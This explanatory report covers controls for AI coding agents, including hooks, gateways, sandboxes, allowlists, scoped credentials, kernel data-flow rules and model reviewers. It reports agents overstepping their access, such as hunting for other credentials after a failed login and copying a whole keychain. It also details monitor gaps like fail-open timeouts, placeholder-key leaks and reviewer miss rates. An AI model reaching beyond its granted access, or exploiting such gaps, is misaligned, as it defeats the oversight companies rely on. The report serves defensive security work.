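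Network inspection on the laptop is a third option. According to Appel, Defender uses it for agents without suitable hooks, checking the traffic between the agent and its model for prompt injection. In November 2026 the inspection covered OpenClaw, Ollama's desktop app and two versions of the ChatGPT desktop app. It doesn't work with agents that use HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's basic protocol. It also doesn't work with agents that use certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only particular security certificates and so rejects the inspector's. A vendor could adopt either one for good security reasons and unintentionally block the inspection.

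The three methods compare as follows:

| | Hooks | Gateway | Network inspection on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Prompts, tool calls and results, including local commands and file reads, where the vendor provides a hook | Model or MCP traffic that passes through it | Traffic between the agent and its model, after decryption |
| Agents covered | Those with hooks, each with its own set-up | Any agent that the company can route through it | In Defender, a short list of products |
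| Source of delay | A program start and a check at each hook | An extra network stop and any checks there | Decryption and a check of each exchange |
| Dependence on the agent's vendor | High, since the vendor chooses the events and must run the hooks reliably | Lower, but the harness must accept the gateway's address | Moderate, since a change in the agent's network methods can end coverage |

The delay depends mostly on the check, not the method. An agent that makes 300 tool calls in a night, with a hook before and after each one, triggers 600 checks. At a fifth of a second each, they add two minutes. If each took the 12 seconds that Defender allows in Copilot, they would add two hours. Uber's two-stage detector, which uses language models, averaged 18.5 seconds per task in tests. That is fast enough for reviewing a session afterwards but too slow to run before every command.

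Hooks miss some activity, including uploads like Grok Build's, which involved no tool call. A proxy, which relays a machine's outgoing traffic, could at least have recorded the uploads' size and destination, but it would have to decrypt encrypted traffic to read the contents. According to its description on Glama, Pipelock, an open-source proxy for agents, scans the contents of encrypted connections only if the company turns on interception. Otherwise it checks only the host name and web address. Pipelock also signs a record of each decision, and does so outside the agent, which makes the record harder for a compromised agent to alter.

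A hook can also stop actions that never reach an MCP gateway, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder on a laptop. A company with many kinds of agent will probably want both, with hooks on its main coding agents and a gateway in front of its important services. Cisco's open-source tool DefenseClaw combines hooks and a local proxy for nine agents, including Codex and Cursor. Cisco warns that the tool does not prove any agent or interaction to be free of risk.

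### Checks on hosted agents

A company can't install its own program on a provider's servers, so it depends on the checks the provider allows. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building custom agents, can request a decision from an outside security service before each tool call. The service may be Defender, another vendor's product or one the company has built.

In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent looks up the address and prepares the message, but the blind-copy field contains a second address unrelated to the request. Before the email is sent, Copilot Studio gives the security service the user's message, the recent conversation, earlier tool results, the agent's reason for choosing the tool, and the values the agent plans to use. The service tells Copilot Studio to block the call because of the second address, and the email is never sent.

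With Defender as the service, the user gets a notice and the security team gets an alert, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. If the company has not connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, the blocking still works but the alerts don't appear. The missing alerts matter when another program starts the agent automatically, because there may be no user to read the notice. Copilot Studio stops processing the request after a denial, whereas Claude Code lets the model continue. Stopping prevents the agent from looking for another way to send the email, but it also means that a false alarm ends the whole task.

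If the service doesn't reply within one second, Microsoft lets the tool run by default. An administrator can choose to block the tool instead when the service is slow or returns an error, although Microsoft's guide for developers mentions only the default. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* confirms that the administrator's choice applies to late replies too. Blocking is safer for an agent that can send money or customer data, but the agent then depends on the security service always being fast and available.

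The one-second limit leaves little time to reason about intent. CrowdStrike's product examines only the tool's name and input values, although Copilot Studio sends much more. The product could flag a blind-copy address that company policy forbids, but it couldn't tell whether the user had asked for an unusual address. Copilot Studio also offers no check after a tool has run. The outside service therefore can't inspect a web page before the model reads it, which Defender can do on a laptop, and has to catch the harmful action that follows. Microsoft's built-in protection against prompt injection in Copilot Studio may catch the page earlier.

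The check doesn't cover every hosted agent. Copilot Studio skips it for classic agents, which follow fixed steps instead of letting a model choose the tools. Agents registered in Microsoft's Agent 365 have a separate Defender check. According to Trent, it covers only tool calls that pass through supported or registered MCP servers.

Some hooks don't run when a coding agent is hosted in the cloud. Cursor's cloud agents run a project's hooks and, on the Enterprise plan, the company's hooks, but not those in a developer's home folder. They sometimes begin by exploring the code in a read-only environment, where no hooks run. Cursor's dedicated hooks for MCP calls don't run in the cloud either. A company that uses one of those hooks to block a risky MCP tool on its laptops would need to block it another way in the cloud, for example at an MCP gateway.

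## What can be limited from outside the agent?

Hooks and permission rules depend on the harness, which may have faults and can't check everything a script does once it starts. The operating system, the network and the services an agent calls can enforce limits of their own. If the operating system refuses to open a file, it doesn't matter what the model requested. But these limits take no account of what the developer asked for, so they can also stop legitimate work.

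### Limits in the operating system

Claude Code and Codex both build their sandboxes from operating-system features, using Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits apply to every program a command starts. If the agent runs a test script and the script tries to change a file in another project, the operating system blocks the change, even though the harness checked only the request to run the test. A rule that matches a command's text is weaker, because the agent can usually get the same access through another command or a script.

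By default, commands in Codex's sandbox can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. According to OpenAI, the project's version history and Codex's own settings stay read-only even inside the project folder. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's sandbox has similar protections because a command that could edit the agent's settings could give itself more permissions.

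Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on. Once it is on, shell commands can write to the project folder but can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no ready-made list of credentials to protect, so a company has to name each file itself. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file-reading tool can still open a file that the company has blocked in the sandbox settings. A permission rule against reading the file stops both the tool and shell commands, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox.

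Two other defaults are risky for unattended work. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it, and in the mode that skips approvals the retry runs without a prompt. Administrators can change both defaults so that Claude Code exits when the sandbox is unavailable and never retries a command outside it. The sandbox doesn't support Windows directly, so a company that requires it on Windows machines has to run Claude Code inside Windows' Linux subsystem or a container.

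Coding agents differ in how much sandboxing they include. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Codex's sandbox as the most serious investment among them. As of July 2026, Mistral Vibe had no sandbox and OpenCode relied only on policy rules. A company can add a sandbox to such agents from outside. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one that uses existing Linux features and needs no administrator rights. It starts in about 5 milliseconds, so running 300 commands overnight, each in a new sandbox, would add about 1.5 seconds.

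### Containers and virtual machines

A company can also run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and network settings but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs open files, start other programs and connect to the network. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which isolates the agent more strongly but takes more work to set up. In *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for fully unattended runs, because file tools, MCP servers and hooks operate outside it. It recommends a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the sandbox to all of Claude Code.

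How much a container protects depends on what the company puts in it. An agent that can change the invoicing folder can still damage the invoicing code, and if the folder contains a password, the agent can read it. But the developer's SSH keys, browser passwords and other projects can stay outside the container. The Uber agent that searched for other credentials after a failed login would have found far fewer in a well-designed container.

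None of these boundaries changes what the harness sends to the model. Anthropic points out that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. Isolation therefore prevents credential leaks like Uber's only if it also stops the agent from reading the credentials.

Hosted services can keep secrets from an agent by doing the work that needs them before the agent starts. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex first runs a setup phase, which can use the network and any secrets the customer has configured, and then removes the secrets before starting the agent. If the rounding test needs a library from a private registry, the setup phase can log in and download it without giving the agent the password. This wouldn't work for a test that has to log in to a live database. Anthropic's hosted sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give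 the agent a more limited credential for the repository.

Containers are harder to require than the command sandbox. A company can enforce Claude Code's built-in sandbox through managed policy, but Claude Code doesn't check whether it is running in a container. To keep every agent in a container, the company has to use device management or software controls to prevent developers from installing Claude Code outside containers.

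### Network allowlists

A network allowlist names the addresses an agent may reach. It works best together with file limits, because an agent without network limits could send out any file it can read, and one without file limits could alter a program or settings file that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

On Linux, a sandboxed Claude Code command can't connect to the network directly. It has to use a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested hostname against an allowlist. The list starts empty, and in an ordinary session Claude Code prompts the user to approve each new host. In the mode that skips approvals, the proxy allows unlisted hosts unless an administrator or user has made the list strict. A company that lets agents work overnight in that mode needs the strict setting, or the allowlist will have little effect. The list also doesn't cover Claude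 Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows permission rules instead.

OpenAI described its own settings for Codex in May 2026. Staff can choose between a read-only sandbox and one that can write to the workspace, but they cannot turn the sandbox off. Codex uses a cached index for web searches instead of fetching live pages. Its network policy has three parts:

- **Allowed domains:** In the published example, these are OpenAI's own addresses and a Microsoft login page.
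- **Denied domains:** The example names pastebin.com, where anyone can post text.
- **Unfamiliar domains:** Codex needs approval before it connects, which may come from a second model instead of a person.

OpenAI keeps Codex's logins, including those for MCP servers, in the operating system's secure credential store instead of a plain file. This makes accidental exposure less likely, but in the case Fishbein reported, an agent copied a Mac's entire keychain to get one token. The setting also covers only Codex's own logins, so it doesn't protect a database password in a project file. OpenAI also requires staff to sign in through ChatGPT and use only the company's workspace, so Codex activity appears in the company's compliance logs.

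Two other settings make work easier but reduce protection. Codex can write to the whole folder where developers keep their projects, so an agent fixing the invoicing code could also change code in a neighbouring project. Some common commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that look up pull requests or inspect servers. These commands only read data, but they may return sensitive information if the developer's account can access it. OpenAI has not published figures on how many harmful actions the set-up has stopped.

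### Whose account does the agent use?

An agent that uses a developer's account can reach everything the developer can, unless something else limits it. In Shteinberg's example, the ChatGPT desktop app could reach an encryption key and virtual servers only through its user's Amazon account. As long as the agent and the developer share an account, the company can't remove the agent's permissions at the cloud service without also removing them from the developer, who may need them.

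A shared account also makes it harder to tell who acted. If the agent deleted one of those virtual servers, the cloud service's log might list only the developer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this kind of account sharing impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent then presents a token, a digital pass that identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. The service can record both and give the agent fewer rights than the user.

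Microsoft has started to give agents their own accounts. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a preview in which agents get a separate standard account on the computer and a contained workspace with its own desktop. By mid-2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described containment and identity as basic parts of Windows. Microsoft Entra, the company's directory of users and applications, also offers agent identities with their own identifiers and no passwords.

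Giving agents separate identities doesn't guarantee clear logs. According to Microsoft, one set of its activity logs records agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as ordinary users, so an investigator has to combine those logs with sign-in records to tell which entries came from agents. Several agent identities can also share a parent, called a blueprint, that holds their login credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that if the blueprint's credentials are compromised, all of those identities may be affected.

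The company can also keep long-lasting credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that holds the real credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. When the agent needs a service, the vault either makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. For the invoicing task, the token might let the agent open a pull request but not merge it. Anyone who stole the token would have little time and few ways to misuse it. Expiry offers less protection against the agent itself, which can keep requesting new tokens during an overnight run.

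Many services define rights too broadly for this kind of control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a permission to read files, which doesn't specify the task, the relevant documents or who may receive their contents, and doesn't expire when the task ends. Individually harmless permissions can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token that lets an agent read documents and send email also lets it email a confidential document to an outsider. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the system proposed in *Bounded Agents* keeps a session history so that it can reject such combinations.

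It is also hard to predict what access an agent will need. The rounding error might be in the invoicing code or in a shared library that another team owns. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies how to set minimum rights for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. In November 2026, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence) was still inviting comments, and NIST had not published its planned practical guide.

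### Rules that follow data through the kernel

An ordinary sandbox can block a file or block the network, but it usually can't block the network only for programs that have read the file. Researchers have built systems that can do this in the Linux kernel using eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs that run whenever another program opens a file, starts a process or makes a connection. The kernel first checks that each of these small programs will finish and use memory safely, according to Zheng and colleagues, whose AgentSight uses eBPF only to observe.

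Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, use eBPF to enforce rules as well. One of their examples forbids data from a `.env` file to reach the network. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a privileged program loads the rule. The agent can add restrictions of its own later but can't weaken this one.
2. One of the agent's commands reads the file, and ActPlane attaches a label to that process.
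3. The label spreads to any process it starts and any file it writes.
4. A labelled process tries to connect to an outside address. ActPlane blocks the connection and tells the agent which rule applied.

In tests with 190 simulated stretches of coding work, ActPlane led to the correct outcome in 75.8%, compared with 45% to 49% for three methods that check prompts or tool calls. Its advantage was largest when a script carried out the forbidden action. Agents complied after 97.7% of detected violations when they received the explanation in the last step, compared with 31.4% when they received a refusal without an explanation.

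ActPlane still failed to correct 28 of 114 violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 compliant runs. Most of the wrongful interference came from overly broad rules, which a model had translated from written policies and the kernel then enforced as written. With up to 100 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed the tested workloads by no more than 8.4%.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler policy that a person must approve. For each listed file, the person chooses whether to allow access, deny it, or allow reading but then cut off the network. ContractWarden checks each attempt to send data, so a program can't get around the restriction by opening a connection before it reads the file. It passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests.

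ContractWarden slowed three file-heavy workloads by about 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical computer. A fixed version of ActPlane slowed the same workloads by 33% to 179%, far more than its developers had measured. The workloads did little except open and read files, so a coding agent, which spends much of its time waiting for a model, would probably slow down much less.

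Cutting off the network could nevertheless end an agent's session. ContractWarden passes the restriction to any program that reads the command's output through a pipe, a common way for programs to exchange data. If the harness receives the output that way, it would presumably lose its connection to the model too. This fits the rule, since the harness would otherwise send the secret to the model's provider, but it makes the rule impractical for files that agents often need. ContractWarden also doesn't protect files that nobody has listed.

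*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, recommends kernel-level enforcement as a backstop. The kernel can block forbidden actions, but without other information it can't inspect encrypted messages or judge whether an action fits the user's request. ActPlane and ContractWarden run only on Linux, so they wouldn't help with an agent on a Mac.

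### One secrets file, two destinations

Suppose the agent fixing the rounding test reads a `.env` file containing a database password. It tries to send the password to an unknown domain, either because of hidden instructions or by mistake. When that fails, it tries to upload it to the code host where the company keeps its repositories. Each limit in the table is applied on its own.

| Limit | Reading the file | Sending to the unknown domain | Uploading to the approved code host |
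|---|---|---|---|
| Block on reading the file | Stops it | The agent has no password to send | The agent has no password to send |
| Placeholder instead of the password | Gives the agent a meaningless value | Sends only the placeholder | Sends only the placeholder, if the settings are narrow enough |
| Container or virtual machine without network rules | Allows it if the file is inside | Allows it | Allows it |
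| Network allowlist | No effect | Stops it | Allows it |
| Narrow rights at the code host | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the agent's token doesn't permit the upload |
| Short-lived password | No effect | Allows it, but the password soon expires | Allows it, but the password soon expires |
| Kernel rule that cuts off the network after reading | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it, along with harmless uploads |
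| Rule that tracks where sensitive data goes | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it, but allows uploads of other data |

A network allowlist can't stop an agent from sending secrets to an allowed code host, because it checks the destination and not the content. If an agent uploads finished code and a stolen password to the same host, the list must allow both or neither. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for data to leave. The traffic is usually encrypted, but a proxy that decrypts it could search for known types of secret, though it might miss one in an unfamiliar form.

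Narrowing the rights of the company's token at the code host restricts only uploads that use that token, not uploads that use somebody else's account.

Claude Code can mask credentials so that an agent can use a key without reading it. Commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved service. But unless the company names the hosts that should receive the key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every host on the allowlist. Uploading the placeholder to a code host on the allowlist might then deliver the real key. On Macs, Claude Code blocks access to a masked file instead of substituting its contents.

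*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that judges an upload by where its data came from. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but not a confidential list of servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the list made the report confidential.

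Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network request at a proxy. It traces what the command reads and writes, and applies the changes only if policy permits them. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack whose effects it could trace. These results exclude attacks that worked through databases or background services, and those that broke no rule about data flow.

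Tether also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set of tasks and 5.0% in the other, partly because it traces data cautiously. If a script reads a secret and then writes an unrelated file, Tether treats the new file as secret too. At these rates, it would block roughly 4,600 to 10,000 harmless sessions a day at Uber's volume of 200,000 daily sessions. Real sessions differ from the test tasks, but a company would probably want to reserve such a system for its most sensitive data.

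The simplest way to protect the password in the `.env` file is to keep it out of the agent's reach. The rounding test probably doesn't need the live database. If it needs a database at all, the company can supply a test copy with a separate password that gives no access to customer data.

### What tight limits cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much tight limits hindered 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by running commands. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only 205 approved domains and write to only a few folders, and they could not gain administrator rights.

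Across all 12 combinations, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, so a company would need to test its own agents under its own policy before choosing one.

These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary coding work. Seven tasks were impossible under the policy, for example because they required an action it forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, about three-quarters of the drop. An agent on a company laptop often runs without those rights already, so adding the file and network limits might reduce its success much less.

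Blocked agents rarely gave up. Restrictions hardly changed the share of runs that stopped early, but timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code. An agent running overnight may therefore spend hours on a workaround that a developer could have made unnecessary by granting one permission. A limit on time or spending would at least reduce the waste.

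A company can predict much of this drop in success before it runs any agents. On tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy, average success fell by 2 points, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Where that solution no longer worked but another was possible, success fell by almost 16 points. A team could run its normal build and tests inside the proposed sandbox. If the invoicing tests pass, the agent will probably work well there too.

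Network rules caused 90.5% of the blocked actions, but a fairly short allowlist can still be enough for the agent's tasks. The benchmark's solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which were not on the approved list. In all but one task, the agent could have gotten an equivalent file or tool from an approved host. A company can reduce failures by approving one good source for each kind of package and telling the agent to use it.

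Much of the upkeep comes from tools that don't work inside a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation lists Docker, which runs containers, and most database clients among the tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. On Macs, Git connections over SSH also fail. The quickest fix is often to run the tool outside the sandbox, but it then has the developer's full access. Where possible, Anthropic recommends keeping the tool inside and giving the sandbox access to one more folder or host.

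Somebody has to maintain these exceptions as projects change. When administrators require the sandbox, recent versions of Claude Code ignore exceptions that come from a project's own files, so the security team has to add those that approved tools need. OpenAI uses Codex's logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where its settings need adjustment. The same logs could help a company find and remove exceptions that no agent has used for months.

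## Who decides on a risky action when no person is present?

Permission settings usually allow some actions, forbid others, and require approval for the rest. The actions that require approval are difficult to handle at night. If the agent fixing the rounding test needs a library from an unfamiliar site at two in the morning, the sandbox can block the download, but it can't determine whether the task justifies an exception. During the day, the harness would prompt the developer for approval, but that is a weaker check than it seems, even when the developer is at the keyboard.

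### Approvals that nobody thinks about

Li and colleagues found that some people at Uber approved more than 50 actions in a single session, while many others consistently ran agents with approvals off and no sandbox. They conclude that approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many, "means no real oversight".

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without reading, since most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read them, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

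Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better with code they care about. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic alternative. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

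Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that learned from their past approvals might therefore infer that they wanted actions they had approved only because they were tired.

Reviewing a request carefully doesn't help if it contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

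A log can show who approved a command and when, and Codex's telemetry also shows whether the decision came from a user or from the configuration. Neither shows whether the person understood the request. For better evidence, a company could check whether requests describe the action's effects, how many requests each person handles, and how often they refuse. It could also insert harmless test requests, as Anthropic did.

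Asking a person to review more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 25 requests and a test set of 125 actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This pattern follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, so the exact figures mean little. Anthropic's testers also missed most dangerous commands before they could have been tired.

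A company can reduce approval requests by letting agents work freely inside a sandbox. This cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The company still needs a way to decide on the remaining requests.

### Rules for single commands

A fixed rule settles the decision in advance. Codex supports command-prefix rules, which compare the beginning of a command with a pattern. OpenAI has published two rules from its own configuration that let commands run outside the sandbox without approval. One covers `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display pull requests on GitHub. The other covers `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a cluster of servers. A command that begins with `gh pr merge` matches neither rule, so it doesn't get this permission. Other rules can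 block a command or require approval for it.

These rules work the same way day and night, and nobody has to wait for a decision. But a prefix may cover far more commands than its author intended. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow prefixes such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, and warns against `python`, which would cover any Python program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file even let Codex start another copy of itself with all approvals off.

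Even a narrow rule can't account for the files a command uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to rebuild a program. It deletes temporary files in one project, but in another the build instructions make it delete the source code and its history. `cargo test` has a similar problem, because the agent may have written the tests a minute earlier.

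### Rules for sequences

Some violations consist of two actions that are each acceptable. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies that take earlier actions into account. They define a policy j as a function

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

The result is the probability that the next action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent, along with registered facts such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
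- Pᵢ is the path so far, a list of completed steps with the type, input and output of each.
- s* is the proposed action. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ is information shared across agents, such as which of them have handled restricted data.

The same inputs must always produce the same result, so an auditor can reproduce a decision later. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, so it can't forbid a combination of two permitted actions.

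One of the example policies covers an agent that reads a file and then sends a message. The policy requires a sensitivity rating for each piece of data, say from 0 to 4. If the proposed action sends data outside the company, the score is the highest rating the agent has encountered so far, divided by the maximum possible rating. Otherwise the score is 0.

In one run, the invoicing agent reads a public tax table, rated 0, and then proposes an email to a supplier. The email scores 0/4 = 0, and the agent can send it. In another run, the agent reads a customer list, rated 3. Reading the list scores 0 because nothing leaves the company. But when the agent then proposes the same email to the same supplier, the email scores 3/4 = 0.75.

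If several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as

v = 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ).

If a second policy scores the email at 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The company decides what happens at each level, such as asking a person or ending the task.

The 0.75 comes from the company's own ratings, not from the measured frequency of leaks, so it is better read as a ranking than as a probability. The formula for combining scores also treats the policies as independent, which is doubtful when two of them concern the same email. Once the agent has read the customer list, every later message to an outsider scores at least 0.75, even if it contains no customer data. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, avoids some of these false alarms by tracing the data itself.

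This framework treats human approval as a step in the agent's path. One example policy blocks outside actions by high-risk agents unless the path already contains an approval. As written, a single approval at the start would cover every later message, so a company would have to tie each approval to a particular action. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Their method works only if every action passes through the policy check.

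### Duties and exceptions

An action may also be acceptable only if another action follows it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei, which is based on the logic of duties and permissions. Besides permissions and prohibitions, its policies can include obligations, which are duties attached to a permission, and dispensations, which release an agent from a duty.

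In one example, an agent is allowed to install software on a managed server but must then notify the chief information security officer. The system adds this duty to the tool's result and sets a deadline. If the agent doesn't notify the officer in time, the system escalates. The deadline is important because the agent receives the duty as text, which the model might ignore.

Another policy forbids agents to export regulated data but makes an exception for agents with a credential from the company's compliance authority. The policy names that authority, so a credential from anyone else doesn't count. It also explicitly gives the exception priority over the ban, whereas in a simpler system the result may depend on which rule comes first. If no rule matches or the check fails, AgenticRei denies the action.

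These ideas suit overnight work. A company could, for example, let an agent restart a test server on condition that it reports the restart to the server's owner by 9 a.m. The technology is still a prototype. Its decisions took less than 10 milliseconds in early measurements, but it only simulates the credential check, and Joshi and colleagues had not finished connecting it to production agents.

### What 60,000 labelled cases can show

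In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a rule-based system on a much larger scale. VeriWeave denies an action if any matching rule forbids it. It sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. Otherwise it allows the action. A production deployment with an approved change ticket, test results and a rollback plan can still go to a person, because the policy may require someone to take responsibility for it.

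The main test used 60,000 artificial cases in five domains, from public administration to software engineering. A program generated them in 30 batches of 2,000, each from a different random seed, and some cases contained forged or outdated evidence. Another program, called an oracle, labelled each case with the correct answer. VeriWeave's mean accuracy was 0.9888, so it got roughly 670 cases wrong. It never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent for review, a mistake that ordinary role-based access control made in about half of all cases.

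Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the oracle encodes the same rules about evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces. The test therefore shows that the software applies its rules correctly, even to forged evidence. When the researchers removed the evidence check, false allows rose to 28.7% of cases. But the test can't show that the rules are right. If they wrongly permitted some kind of export, the oracle would label the export as allowed and count VeriWeave's answer as correct, and another 60,000 cases from the same oracle would not reveal the mistake.

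The cases are also structured records with separate fields for the operation, the purpose and the type of data. A coding agent produces shell commands, which would first have to be translated into those fields.

A smaller test is more informative about human judgment. Two people independently labelled 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched them on 80%. Its 30 errors were all among the 80 actions that the people would have allowed, which it sent to review instead. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the people on 97.3%. Neither system allowed an action that the people would not have, but only 70 cases could have led to that error, so its true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

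At night, each unnecessary review can stall a task until morning. The people agreed perfectly, which also suggests that these cases were fairly clear. When Turan had a model play three different reviewers on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, the three reviewers agreed only moderately.

### Reviewers that are models

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a second model that decides whether to approve an agent's actions in place of a person. The table is based on OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation for Codex's Auto-review and on Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, updated with changes from the August announcement.

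| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary and tool calls that need approval | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, and file changes outside the project |
| What skips review | Anything the sandbox and policy already allow | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, and actions that narrow user rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | The request, user messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | User messages and tool calls only |
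| What it may approve | Low and medium risks within policy, and high risks that the user has sufficiently authorised | Actions that no block rule covers, listed exceptions, and most risky actions that the user clearly requested |
| What it should always refuse | Critical risks | Actions under "hard deny" rules, such as sending secrets outside |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session |

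Auto mode and Codex differ mainly in what the reviewer receives. Auto mode withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer, and withholds tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. (A separate check scans those results before the agent receives them.) As a result, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up. Codex's reviewer can look for the ID in earlier results and run read-only checks, but text from an attacker can also reach it.

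Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on the shared server. Anthropic's list of blocked behaviour also includes searching for other credentials after a failed login, as happened at Uber. Administrators can name the repositories, storage and domains that the company trusts. They can also explicitly prohibit actions, and the harness applies those prohibitions before the reviewer is involved.

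After a denial, both products instruct the agent to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the decision. If denials reach the limit, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn. Claude Code prompts the user, or ends the process if the run has no interface for prompting. An ordinary session left open overnight may still be waiting in the morning, while a scheduled job may have ended hours earlier.

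Codex also lets a user override a denial. The override covers one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again and can still deny. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

### How often do these reviewers make mistakes?

A reviewer can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one. The developers' own tests measured the two errors on different data:

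| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review, artificial actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% | Not measured |
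| Auto-review, artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | Not measured |
| Auto-review, real requests by OpenAI staff | Not measured | At most 0.9% |

If 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked, an agent that makes 300 tool calls in a night would have about one harmless call blocked, which it can usually recover from. The 17% miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

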